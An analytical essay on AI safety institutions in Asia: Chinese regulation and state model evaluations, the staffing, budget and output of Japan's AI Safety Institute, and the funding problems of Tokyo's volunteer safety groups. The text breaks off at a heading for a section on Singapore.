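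A comparison that leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic is less useful for judging whether China neglects safety. The two companies employ a large part of the world's safety staff and make the models that many people use, so much of the American effort is missing. Choosing only Tencent and DeepSeek would similarly improve the Chinese average. It is fairer to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of every other company, including all the Chinese ones.

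### What the state requires

Chinese companies answer to their government on AI far more than American ones do. A company must pass a provincial review and then a national one to get its AI service on the Cyberspace Administration of China's register of approved services. Some companies are in contact with regulators every week or even every day, according to Cognitive Revolution. The government stopped companies from launching ChatGPT-style models for about six months in 2023 while it wrote the rules, a kind of restriction few Western governments have ever placed on a whole industry.

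The rules apply to the service rather than the model. Chinese officials and researchers point out that the largest models have around a trillion parameters, so hardly anybody can run one on a laptop. They focus on the business that offers the model to the public, which the state can inspect. This approach is suited to addressing harms to users. While Labenz was in China, for example, new rules banned minors from using AI companions.

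China's registration system is less suited to catastrophic risks from open-weight models, because a foreign company or criminal group that runs a downloaded model does not have to register in Beijing. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two law scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that they proposed a permanent centre for this work, though they did not think such models urgently needed regulation yet.

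CAICT runs the best-known state tests. Companies volunteer their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes some of the results. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests measured how safely the models write computer code, so they are not direct evidence about loss of control.

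CAICT, a state body with no obvious wish to embarrass the developers, therefore rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk. It also found that one Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT did not name the model and keeps most of its results anonymous. Anonymous results can help a developer if CAICT privately tells it which model is its own, but they don't help a hospital choose between two models.

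In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The results it published during 2025 had covered only coding security and hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In its first results of the year, agents that run on people's own devices rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

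The authorities have since begun building another safety benchmark for large models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations, which are safety problems in the broad sense (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Chinese rules do not require developers to have people attack their frontier models regularly to find weaknesses. The system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on companies promptly reporting problems to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan.

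Official policy documents go further than the requirements. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly adds loss-of-control risks, as Thorbecke noted. The framework guides the people who write detailed standards for companies, but those standards can be slow to follow. TC260, the main standards body, published a plan for the standards that would implement the first framework in January 2025. By April 2026, about seven months after version 2.0 came out, it had not updated the plan. Companies may therefore have to wait some time to learn what the state expects of them on loss of control. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

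### Do companies leave standards to the government?

Labenz's best guess about the broken Seoul promises is that Chinese companies and officials have settled into a division of labour in which the government sets standards and a company that published its own would be overstepping. This fits with the companies speaking to the regulator every week and making their domestic pledge jointly, through an alliance attached to a ministry's think tank.

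The explanation accounts for missing frameworks better than for missing test results, because a company can leave every standard to the state and still publish how its model performed. Half of the companies that Labenz discussed had published some evaluations by July 2026, apparently without objections from the Chinese government.

DeepSeek's policy is harder for Labenz to explain, because it is the company's own standard for frontier risks, with its own tiers and red lines. DeepSeek published it before any law required one, but three months after loss of control appeared in the state's framework and one month after officials announced the plans for legislation. Perhaps companies wait until the government has shown that a subject is safe to discuss, and then feel free to write their own rules. This weaker version of Labenz's explanation still fits the timing, though bad publicity from the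 SemiAnalysis review in October could also have prompted several companies to act at about the same time.

Ordinary commercial reasons explain much of why Chinese AI companies publish so little about safety, even without considering their relationship with the state. A small safety team cannot test every release thoroughly, and a developer racing its rivals has little to gain from delaying a launch to publish a bad result. Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also patchy in other countries, where companies had no similar division of labour with the government. If deference to the state were the main cause, a legal duty to publish would bring a quick improvement in China, but if the companies mainly lack staff and time, they would meet the duty with short, easy tests until they had hired more people.

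## Japan's government AI Safety Institute

Japan's government opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) on 14 February 2024, although the country has no frontier AI developer to regulate. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, had called for it in December 2023, shortly after Britain and the United States announced theirs. J-AISI has far more money than any of Tokyo's volunteer groups, so it is an obvious place to look for the paid work that Möhn could not find.

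J-AISI's secretariat is part of IPA, a public technology agency that rebranded in June 2026 from the Information-technology Promotion Agency to the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with IPA and four research institutes, according to an overview that J-AISI (2026) published in July. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and says that its members work under different information rules and that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group.

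### Staff

Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, put the institute's staff at 31 in April 2026, with a near-term target of 60 and an eventual target of about 200. Many of the staff are on loan from companies and ministries. The three figures match the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute. The 31 include people who also hold posts elsewhere, such as at IPA or RIKEN, a national research institute. On 19 December 2025, a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for 60 staff, and the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for 200, as in Britain.

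The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, but the government has set no date for reaching 200.

The Cabinet Office planned to fill some of the new posts by borrowing 13 officials from the ministries for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. Five would work on sector guidelines, data quality and certification, three on administration, three on security, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on a survey of how people use AI. None of these is mainly a research post. If all 13 came and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and could recruit 16 more before reaching 60. The institute says it is mainly looking for researchers.

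Sixteen research jobs would be a lot for Tokyo, but J-AISI may struggle to fill them. It says AI specialists are generally scarce and civil-service rules limit what it can offer them. The party panel wanted the government to let the institute pay more than civil servants earn.

### The 8.8 billion yen

The institute received 380 million yen (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen (about $56 million) in the one for fiscal 2025. A supplementary budget is money that parliament adds during the year, on top of the regular budget. Koskinen describes the 8.8 billion as J-AISI's budget, which is slightly misleading, because some of it is for work by others. The Cabinet Office listed four uses:

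- methods for testing whether AI systems' output in Japanese is safe, which J-AISI would offer to companies
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which J-AISI would commission from AIST, a national institute for industrial technology
- studies towards a dedicated facility for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release

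The government does not appear to have published how much it has spent. The best evidence is IPA's forecast of purchases for fiscal 2026, updated on 10 June (IPA, 2026).

| Planned purchase | When IPA expected to invite bids |
|---|---|
| Research and drafting for an update of Japan's AI guidelines for business | April–June 2026 |
| Computing services for safety benchmarks and a testing environment | July–September 2026 |
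| Revision of J-AISI's guides, a study of international trends, a new website and a pilot of conformity assessment | July–September 2026 |
| Development and maintenance of safety-testing tools | October–December 2026 |
| Running working groups on AI safety | January–March 2027 |

The forecast lists no prices and does not show which budget each item comes from. IPA warns that its plans may change, but if it kept to them, it had not yet bought the computing services in early June, half a year after ministers announced the expansion. Some of the money was probably under contract by then, but much of it was not.

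### A mandate without penalties

A 2024 government innovation strategy gave J-AISI its role as Japan's central institution for AI safety, before the country had an AI law. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The Act has no penalties, so a developer that refused to let J-AISI test a model would not face a fine under it.

Under Article 16 of the Act, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, such as through deepfakes or copyright infringement, and J-AISI is supposed to provide technical help. The Act also required the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025. Under the plan, J-AISI should immediately expand to about twice its size, carry out technical evaluations of AI models and study the risks that AI poses in practice.

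J-AISI defines "AI safety" broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It aims to reduce physical, psychological and economic harms. This scope allows work on loss of control, but the institute could cover most of it without doing any such work.

### Guides and a testing tool

Most of J-AISI's publications are for companies that build or use AI. One guide explains what to look for when evaluating a system's safety. Another covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute revised both in March 2025, adding detailed procedures from a red-teaming trial on a prototype and material on systems that handle images as well as text. It has since published guidebooks on data quality, on responding to AI incidents and on appointing a chief AI officer.

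The institute has also compared Japanese guidelines with the American AI risk framework from NIST. A company that already follows one can use this kind of comparison, known as a crosswalk, to adopt the other without starting again.

In September 2025 J-AISI released an open-source tool that turns its guides into specific test questions and runs them on an AI system. Without the tool, a company could agree with the guides that its chatbot should not produce harmful text but not know how to check. The Cabinet Office reported that J-AISI had outsourced development of such a tool to the Japanese electronics company NEC and others.

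Partner institutes do much of the research behind J-AISI's work. A September 2025 list (J-AISI, 2025) includes work at the National Institute of Informatics on automated red teaming over several turns of conversation, and work at RIKEN on the principles behind attacks on AI. The National Institute of Informatics also made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese language models, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. Someone who wants to do technical safety research for the Japanese state may therefore do better applying to one of these institutes than to J-AISI.

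### No published test of a frontier model

J-AISI does not appear to have published its own test of any frontier model. Koskinen found none, and the institute's July 2026 overview lists guides, reports and working groups but no such test. The closest it has come is taking part in joint exercises with foreign safety institutes, and the reports from those exercises deal largely with how to test models in different languages.

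In April, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies because it was short of people and money. It said J-AISI lacked the research staff and resources to build testing tools or evaluate models itself. J-AISI also did not check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and had not managed to direct the work of the national research institutes, according to the Cabinet Office.

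Work on a testing environment has since begun. Ajay, the research engineer at the Tokyo start-up building it, described spending about two months on frontier-model evaluations with people from J-AISI and the Cabinet Office. This is technical work, but it is preparation for tests, and a contractor's employee is doing it.

J-AISI also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, when the company's head, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. The two sides agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on how AI is developing. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models, though the government hopes to test new products from companies that sign such memoranda.

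Britain's AI Security Institute has much more experience than Japan's, but even it can't count on access to new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the British institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. The institute still had access to some of OpenAI's newest models afterwards, since it published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

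But lack of access cannot be the main reason J-AISI has published no tests, because anyone can download the leading Chinese models. FAR.AI, which is not a government body, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards. If J-AISI had the staff, it could do the same in Japanese, which few foreign testers know well.

### Britain and South Korea

The Japanese government uses Britain's institute as its model, and the gap between the two is large.

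| | J-AISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31 (April 2026) | More than 200 (September 2025) |
| Target | 60, then 100, eventually 200 | 300 |
| Recent funding | 8.8 billion yen (about £44 million) | £240 million from the 2025 spending review, and £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Frontier models tested | None published | More than 30 |
| Grants to outside researchers | No | Yes |

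J-AISI trails the British institute by more in staff than in money. Its 8.8 billion yen comes to 284 million for each of its 31 staff. The British institute's £240 million comes to about 240 million yen for each of 200 staff, and has to last several years. This comparison overstates Japan's relative funding, because some of the 8.8 billion yen is for AIST and the British figure excludes the newer £120 million. Still, J-AISI now seems to lack staff more than money.

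The AI Security Institute publishes findings about what AI systems can do. It has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks, and published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. J-AISI's guides mostly explain how companies can investigate such capabilities themselves.

South Korea is a more realistic model in one respect. The Korean government runs a national competition in which Korean teams develop large general-purpose models, and the Korean institute tests each model for performance and safety every six months. This is the institute's own account, from a speaker whom Ajay quotes. The speaker believed that very few safety institutes test on a fixed schedule.

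The Korean institute tests national models, which may not be close to the frontier, so the tests may reveal little about the most dangerous abilities. But they give the institute's staff regular practice and do not depend on a company in San Francisco. Japan could copy them fairly easily. Its government already subsidises computing power for Japanese developers through its GENIAC programme, and Takaichi has called for a Japanese general-purpose model. The government could make a safety test by J-AISI a condition of the subsidy.

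The Cabinet Office's comparison of staff and budgets covers Britain and the United States but not South Korea. Without comparable Korean figures, it is hard to judge whether the Korean institute achieves more than J-AISI with similar resources or just has more people.

### Why the money creates few research jobs

At 10 million yen each, 8.8 billion yen would employ 880 researchers for a year, but J-AISI cannot use the money that way. It has no grant programme, so independent researchers cannot apply to it for funding. Japan's other public money for safety research and development mostly goes through GENIAC and projects commissioned by NEDO, a state technology agency. Koskinen notes that both are designed for companies and consortia rather than non-profits.

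Supplementary money is also badly suited to permanent salaries, because there may be none next year. The party panel wanted the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry to pay J-AISI a stable operating grant, but in April the Cabinet Office was still describing this as something to consider. Until the institute gets such a grant, it is safer for it to commission work with an end date than to hire someone for ten years.

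The institute buys that work through IPA's tenders. IPA's *「信頼とイノベーションが両立するAI社会の実現に向けた事業実証ワーキング活動の推進業務」に係る一般競争入札* (2026) invited bids to run J-AISI's working groups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment until March 2027. The contractor arranges about 12 meetings for each group, writes the minutes, drafts guidelines and produces publicity material. It should also run safety tests where possible, so some of the work is technical.

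A small research group would find it very hard to win such a contract. Bidders need one of the top two grades in the government's rating of suppliers. The contractor receives nothing until the whole job is finished, so it must be able to pay its staff from its own funds for about a year. It also has to transfer the rights in its results to IPA and get written permission before publishing them. A consulting firm can accept these terms, but a researcher who needs publications to get her next job would probably seek other funding.

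J-AISI gets some of its expert labour free. A task force of companies discusses how to improve its testing tool, and IPA's *「AIセーフティ評価環境の検討推進および普及促進業務」に係る一般競争入札* (2026) describes the members as unpaid volunteers. IPA pays a contractor to organise their meetings, and the contractor can pay someone else to do the members' testing if it becomes too much work. The volunteers presumably have salaries from their companies, so the arrangement costs them little, but it creates no jobs outside those companies.

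### The institute's reasons

J-AISI's official purpose helps explain its priorities. In a May 2026 talk, *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), Murakami said the institute aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Safety partly serves that aim, because companies may be more willing to adopt AI if they know how to check it.

The government has some reason to worry about low AI adoption. In *AISIへの期待*, a March 2026 presentation to J-AISI's working groups, Cabinet Office official 齊藤 (2026) reported that 27 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. Private investment in AI that year was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States. Given these figures, an official could reasonably consider a hospital's first safety guide more urgent than another study of model deception.

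J-AISI gives a similar reason in its annual report. It describes itself as a technical team, but finds that users understand its work more easily when it also covers the use of AI, rather than only going deeper into safety. It also argues that technology alone cannot solve some problems, such as copyright and personal information in training data.

This explanation differs from the Cabinet Office's, which is that J-AISI wrote guides because it could afford nothing else. Both are probably true to some extent. J-AISI said in slides presented in December 2024 that it "is not an R&D organization", so research was not part of its original job. If money had been the only obstacle, the 2026 purchases should have gone mainly to testing, but they include more guides, more working groups and a new website as well as computing services and testing tools.

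Under the roadmap, the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to build its testing environment first and to be evaluating models by fiscal 2028. The evaluations would cover deepfakes, copyright infringement and whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, but not loss of control. A researcher in Tokyo who wants to study whether a model might resist correction would first have to persuade the institute to take up the subject.

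## Tokyo's volunteer-run safety groups and their search for funding

People in Tokyo who want to study loss of control over AI mostly do it unpaid. Safety gatherings in Japan began in 2018, according to Koskinen, but were irregular until January 2023, when the machine-learning engineer Blaine William Rogers started AI Safety Tokyo. Rogers had looked briefly and concluded that nobody else in the country wanted to work on the subject.

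Möhn had missed Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI and biology at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN and had written a paper in 2018 on possible futures of machine intelligence. Japanese academics had been meeting to discuss AI and society since about 2015, according to Takahashi's talk *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), but Möhn's web search in 2016 had not found them either.

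In its first year, AI Safety Tokyo held 47 weekly seminars, with about seven people at each. Fifty-two people came at least once, including staff from Google, Amazon and the University of Tokyo. By its own count, the group won over at least four mid-career people to AI safety, though two of them were still looking for a way into safety work.

Rogers paid for all this himself. Visa trouble had kept him from seeking a grant at the start, so he later offered an "impact certificate", which lets buyers pay for good work after it has happened. He valued the year's work at $60,000 but offered only 1 per cent of it for sale, for $600. Coefficient Giving named the group on its website as the kind of work it would like to fund, but by 2025 it had never funded the group.

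The first large meeting was the Japan AI Alignment Conference, held in March 2023 by Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for it. Of the 65 participants, 27 came from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 watched online. Araya then hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* said it was too early to tell whether the conference had started a research field or only a conversation among a few students and companies.

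The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) grew out of that conference. Takahashi chairs it, and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, co-founded it. By June 2024 it had about 100 active members in its online workspace and was preparing what it described as the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Rogers had called it a new Japanese funding organisation. In 2026 it had six board members and almost no budget, so if its founders meant it to give grants, they had not found the money.

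AI Safety Tokyo and the AI company Noeon Research ran the Technical AI Safety conference (TAIS) in Tokyo in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, lists 169 attendees. Noeon and an AI governance group at the University of Oxford organised the May 2026 conference in Oxford, in a venue with room for 300. None of the eight speakers announced on the event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, worked at a Japanese institution.

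Koskinen blames the move on the lack of funded organisations in Tokyo that could have kept the conference there. Another likely reason is that Rogers, one of its organisers, had moved back to Britain in late 2024. He chaired a panel at the Oxford conference as a member of Noeon's staff. A salary in Tokyo might have kept him there, but he may have left for reasons unrelated to money.

*Case for funding AI safety in Japan* lists the groups as they stood in 2026.

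| Group | People | Budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none | Technical safety research |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none | Technical and governance research |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly seminars, governance work, conferences |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none | Monthly panel talks for researchers |
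| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month | Telling the public about extreme AI risks |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | Half of one full-time post | A course in technical AI safety |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none | Student chapters, translation, hackathons |

That is a little over 100 people, though some are probably counted twice. Ajay, for example, does research with Shiba AI Lab and also teaches the technical course. Together the groups put on about 80 events in a year, and Shiba's researchers have presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. So the conversation that Conjecture hoped to start did continue. But the groups expect to have only enough money in 2027 to employ the equivalent of 2.5 people full-time.

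### Paid safety work elsewhere in Japan

The volunteers do only a small part of Japan's safety research, broadly defined. Universities, state institutes and companies fund much more, mostly to make Japanese language models behave better.

*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,800 sensitive questions in Japanese, each with a suggested safe answer. Most of the team worked at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, but some of the work came from Kagoshima University, where Möhn had found almost nobody to talk to about AI safety. People wrote all the questions by hand, and 27 per cent involved something specific to a culture or region, although the researchers had not asked for this. One topic is the "ore-ore" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, according to J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI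 Partnership* (2025). A translated English test would probably leave it out.

The team then used the questions and answers to train a Japanese model. Its rate of harmful answers on a separate set of test questions fell from 44.5 to 15.3 per cent, and it remained as useful as before on ordinary questions. GPT-4 marked the answers, and its scores matched the average human score about as closely as the human markers' scores matched each other. The test questions were all direct, so the result does not show how the model would respond to someone trying to trick it. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed how much a model's responses to direct questions and to attempts to trick it can differ.

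Some Japanese companies also pay staff to work on safety. SB Intuitions, the language-model company of the telecoms group SoftBank, has a Responsible AI Team that attacks its models to find weaknesses and trains them to behave more safely, according to a talk by team member Wataoka (2025). In February 2026 the company began joint safety research with NICT, the state institute for communications technology (NICT, 2026). LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, had a paper on aligning language models accepted at ICML 2026 (*4 papers accepted at ICML 2026*, 2026). Two of the paper's five authors are at the University of Tokyo and RIKEN.

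Public money also reaches several universities through contracts. AIST, the industrial technology institute, and Citadel AI, a Tokyo start-up, hold a state contract for work on evaluating AI safety. They subcontract parts of it to the University of Tokyo, Nagoya University and two others, according to AIST's *Information Technology*. Tohoku University's *Society and AI Research Division*, in the north-east, lists alignment and safety research as part of its work.

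An engineer who is happy to test chatbots for harmful answers can earn a living from safety work in Japan. Yet Rogers reported in 2025 that many regulars at AI Safety Tokyo wanted safety careers and could not find good openings in the country. Perhaps they wanted to work on more extreme risks, which the employers who hire for this testing seem to do little about. Language may also matter, since a foreign researcher with little Japanese would struggle to join a team whose main task is judging Japanese text. AI Safety Tokyo meets in English, while ALIGN runs study groups in Japanese, according to AI Safety Tokyo's seminar invitation page, *勉強会しませんか*.

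### The case for $2.1 million

Koskinen spent about 120 hours collecting budgets and grant applications from Japan's safety groups. He discloses a conflict of interest, as he directs one of the groups that would benefit from more funding. He estimates that the groups' expected budgets for 2027 are $2.1 million short of what would make them most effective. The extra money would let them employ about 35 researchers and ten other staff. It is a little over 0.1 per cent of what donors were expected to give to AI safety worldwide in 2026.

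People close to Koskinen made 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. If 20 of the applications were for salaries and each had a one in five chance of success, all 20 would fail only about 1 per cent of the time. With a one in ten chance each, they would all fail about 12 per cent of the time. The chance of success was therefore probably low, but the failures do not show whether funders overlooked good proposals or turned down weak ones.

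Koskinen gives several reasons why applicants struggle to get funding. Many know of only one or two funders, some cannot lawfully receive foreign money because of their visas or tax status, and others have unclear research plans. He also estimates that winning a Western grant takes 50 to 200 hours. But 200 hours is five weeks of full-time work, and a typical grant covers six to 12 months, so applying would be worthwhile if success were likely. The low chance of success therefore probably deters people more than the paperwork does.

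He knows about a dozen people who ran out of money and left the field. This is the most worrying part of his case, because some had already been through MATS or similar programmes. He has talked to about a third of Japan's safety community and guesses that the real number of departures is two to four times higher, or roughly 25 to 50. He doesn't say over what period these people left. Losing 50 people in one year would be a disaster for a community of 100, but losing a dozen since 2023 would be fairly ordinary in a field where many grants are short.

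His remedy is a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign funders and pass the money on. Twenty researchers who each apply to five funders write 100 applications, but only 25 would be needed if each researcher applied once to the non-profit and it then applied to the five funders. The non-profit could also accept foreign grants for people who cannot receive them directly, and its staff would know the applicants, whom grantmakers in California usually don't know.

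Relying on one organisation has drawbacks. If all five funders turned it down, all 20 researchers would get no funding. Its staff would also be judging friends and colleagues, which is hard to avoid in such a small community, so foreign donors would want some outside check on its decisions.

### What a researcher costs

Koskinen also argues that researchers are cheap to employ in Japan, where the average mid-career researcher earns about 6.5 million yen ($40,000) a year. He compares this with salaries for entry-level research jobs, which he found mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, and then adds employers' costs for taxes, insurance and administration.

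| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $40,000 | $80,000–110,000 |
| Employer's extra costs | 50% | 30% |
| Total | $60,000 | $104,000–143,000 |

On these figures, a researcher costs 1.7 to 2.4 times as much in the United States as in Japan. Koskinen rounds the totals and gets 1.8 to 2.3. Because he compares mid-career pay in Japan with entry-level pay in America, the gap between people of equal experience could be larger. But $40,000 is an average for researchers of all kinds, and someone who could get a safety job in London or a machine-learning job at a Tokyo bank might not accept it.

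The weak yen also accounts for much of the difference. Koskinen's conversion implies a rate of about 160 yen to the dollar. At 110, roughly the rate in 2021, the same Japanese researcher would cost $89,000, and the American one would cost only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much. A donor who promised salaries in yen for several years would take on exchange-rate risk.

A researcher in Tokyo paid $60,000 has to achieve between 42 and 58 per cent as much as an American one to be equally good value. An experienced researcher with colleagues nearby could surely manage that, but it is less certain that a beginner with no supervisor could. Möhn's four years in Kagoshima show how slowly someone can progress alone.

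Koskinen's cost per person does not quite match his total. Forty-five people at $60,000 each would cost $2.7 million, not $2.1 million. Part of the difference comes from posts that already have funding. In his detailed estimate, the money would raise the number of full-time posts from 2.5 to 44. The 41.5 new posts would cost $2.49 million, which is still $390,000 more than his total.

His post links to a spreadsheet with estimates for each organisation, but he does not explain the remaining difference in the post itself. It could have several innocent explanations. If extra costs came to 30 per cent of salary in Japan, as he assumes for America, the 41.5 positions would cost $2.16 million. If about 20 of the researchers received $40,000 grants instead of being employed, the total would be close to $2.1 million. New employees might also start partway through the year. In each case little would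 be left for computing power or travel, so $2.1 million looks slightly low for what he proposes.

A gap of $390,000 would not change a large donor's decision. Koskinen says the plan would work with anything from $1.5 million to $3.2 million. He estimates that relieving the groups' worst staffing problems would take at least $426,000, enough for about seven people at his rate.

### Money or a specialty

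Ajay's *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* is partly a reply to Koskinen. Ajay thinks a country needs a "field strategy" before it needs funding. By this he means a research specialty that suits the country and that its government and researchers pursue together, as Singapore has done with methods for checking AI systems. Without one, he writes, more money will change nothing. A talented researcher abroad would not know what Japan wanted to work on or what job might follow the first one, so even a good salary would not be a reason to move.

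His disclosed interests include his employer's work for J-AISI and his research with Shiba AI Lab, one of the groups that more money could help. He is also drafting a strategy for Japan. If anything, his link to Shiba makes his doubts about funding more credible, because more money could benefit his colleagues.

The people who have already left are the best evidence against his argument. They came to Japan without a national strategy to attract them, and some would presumably have stayed longer if somebody had paid them, whatever the government's priorities. Koskinen also says he has spoken to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in the United States or London if funding were more realistic. People can say this casually without being ready to move, but it suggests that the lack of a specialty isn't keeping most of them away.

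Ajay is more persuasive about careers. Someone whose one-year grant ends in December 2027 faces the same problem again in January 2028. Koskinen agrees that grants of six to 12 months are too short for many people, and he wants a reserve fund to make jobs more secure. That would help, but it would not create the other employers that a researcher in London can turn to. Rogers noticed this too. His members were mostly in mid-career and cared about job security, and he appealed for university supervisors and companies willing to hire them.

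Money might also help to produce a strategy. Ajay praises Safe AI Philippines, which a working party of the Philippine House of Representatives invited to speak on a proposed AI law in July 2026. He credits Philippine groups with helping to shape their government's approach, so they were at work before the strategy was complete. Koskinen says that persuading Japan's AI Safety Institute or Cabinet Office would take many one-to-one meetings. Nobody he knows will do that unpaid, though some would for pay.

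A specialty matters more when a group asks for more money. Koskinen's plan would hire 35 of about 60 unpaid researchers, a far larger share than most safety fellowships accept. The comparison is rough, because the 60 have already shown some commitment, but a funder would want to know who would supervise so many new staff. Thirty-five people working on 35 different subjects could not help each other much, but if they worked on two or three, the stronger researchers could guide the others.

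Ajay doesn't say what Japan's specialty should be. Testing models in Japanese is an obvious candidate, since foreign groups would find it hard and Japanese companies already pay for it. This work would provide careers, but it is quite different from the work on extreme risks that most of the volunteers want to do.

Given these doubts, a donor would probably do better to start with something between Koskinen's minimum and his full plan, and to pay fewer people for longer. Funding ten researchers at $60,000 a year for three years would cost $1.8 million, less than Koskinen wants for 2027 alone, and would show whether people stay in Japan once they have a secure job.

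### Awareness of AI risk

Koskinen says that Japanese politicians and the public have hardly heard of AI risks, especially the risk of human extinction. Takahashi made a milder claim in 2024, saying that Japan had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks and concentrated on immediate ones such as bias, copyright and false information. Japan had been active in AI governance for years by then, so it was not ignoring AI's dangers in general.

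Language is part of the difficulty. Participants at the 2023 conference complained that the word "alignment" translates badly into Japanese, which made it harder to understand what a "misaligned" system would be. Most people who attended TAIS in 2024 lived in Japan, but only about a fifth were native Japanese speakers. Such a conference can train researchers without doing much to change Japanese opinion.

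Conjecture also found a difference in outlook. A senior RIKEN researcher told the 2023 conference that nobody could control a superintelligence but that people might live alongside one. The organisers traced such views to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, though a two-day event is weak evidence for that. The idea of coexistence does have supporters. On 1 January 2026 the AI Alignment Network set up a group to promote "intelligence symbiosis", the idea that humans and AIs should flourish together and protect each other. Its founding manifesto also calls for averting catastrophic risks, so people can hope to live with AI without assuming that it will be friendly.

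In an older reply to Kadoi, a lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for 12 years and helped start AI Safety Tokyo offered a "hunch" that abstract arguments would never catch on in Japan. By this he meant arguments that start from a small chance of one very specific disaster and conclude that people must act now to prevent it. He thought Japanese audiences would respond better to arguments that start from a high chance of social disruption and conclude, more modestly, that people should urgently find out more. Another commenter agreed that concrete arguments ought to do well in such a risk-averse country. He had just spent a weekend discussing AI safety without meeting anyone who had run a safety-critical system such as a nuclear plant.

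The 2023 conference provides some evidence against the hunch. Most of the Japanese participants who answered a survey came away feeling that alignment was urgent, even though the talks had been fairly abstract and technical. But they were researchers who had given up a weekend to attend, and many found the opening talk too fast and too technical.

Ajay reproduces a newspaper front page that fits the lawyer's view better. The day after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a major Japanese newspaper discussed scenarios from *AI 2040*, a speculative account of how AI might develop. Its editors evidently thought a long-range scenario was worth explaining to ordinary readers once a real event had made it relevant. Ajay takes this as a sign that the Japanese public now understands the basics, but one front page is too little evidence for that.

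If so, the groups could use each new incident to explain the larger risks, as long as someone can quickly write about it in Japanese for officials and journalists. Koskinen says that many decision-makers are willing to learn but don't have enough to read in their own language. Two full-time bilingual writers would cost $120,000 a year at his rates, a little over a quarter of his minimum budget.

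## Singapore as an Asian location for safety work

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, is Ajay's main example of a country that chose a specialty. Like Japan, it builds no leading frontier model. It now has a safety hub, a research fellowship, a state institute, a scheme for accrediting AI testers and the first foreign office of an American safety organisation. Most of these date from the past two years.

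An earlier forum post, *AI risk hub in Singapore*, tentatively guessed that a thriving hub there would reduce AI risk by 16 per cent, and described the project as fairly tractable and extremely neglected. Its author had also suggested that MIRI move to Singapore, but MIRI stayed in Berkeley.

### The hub and its fellowship

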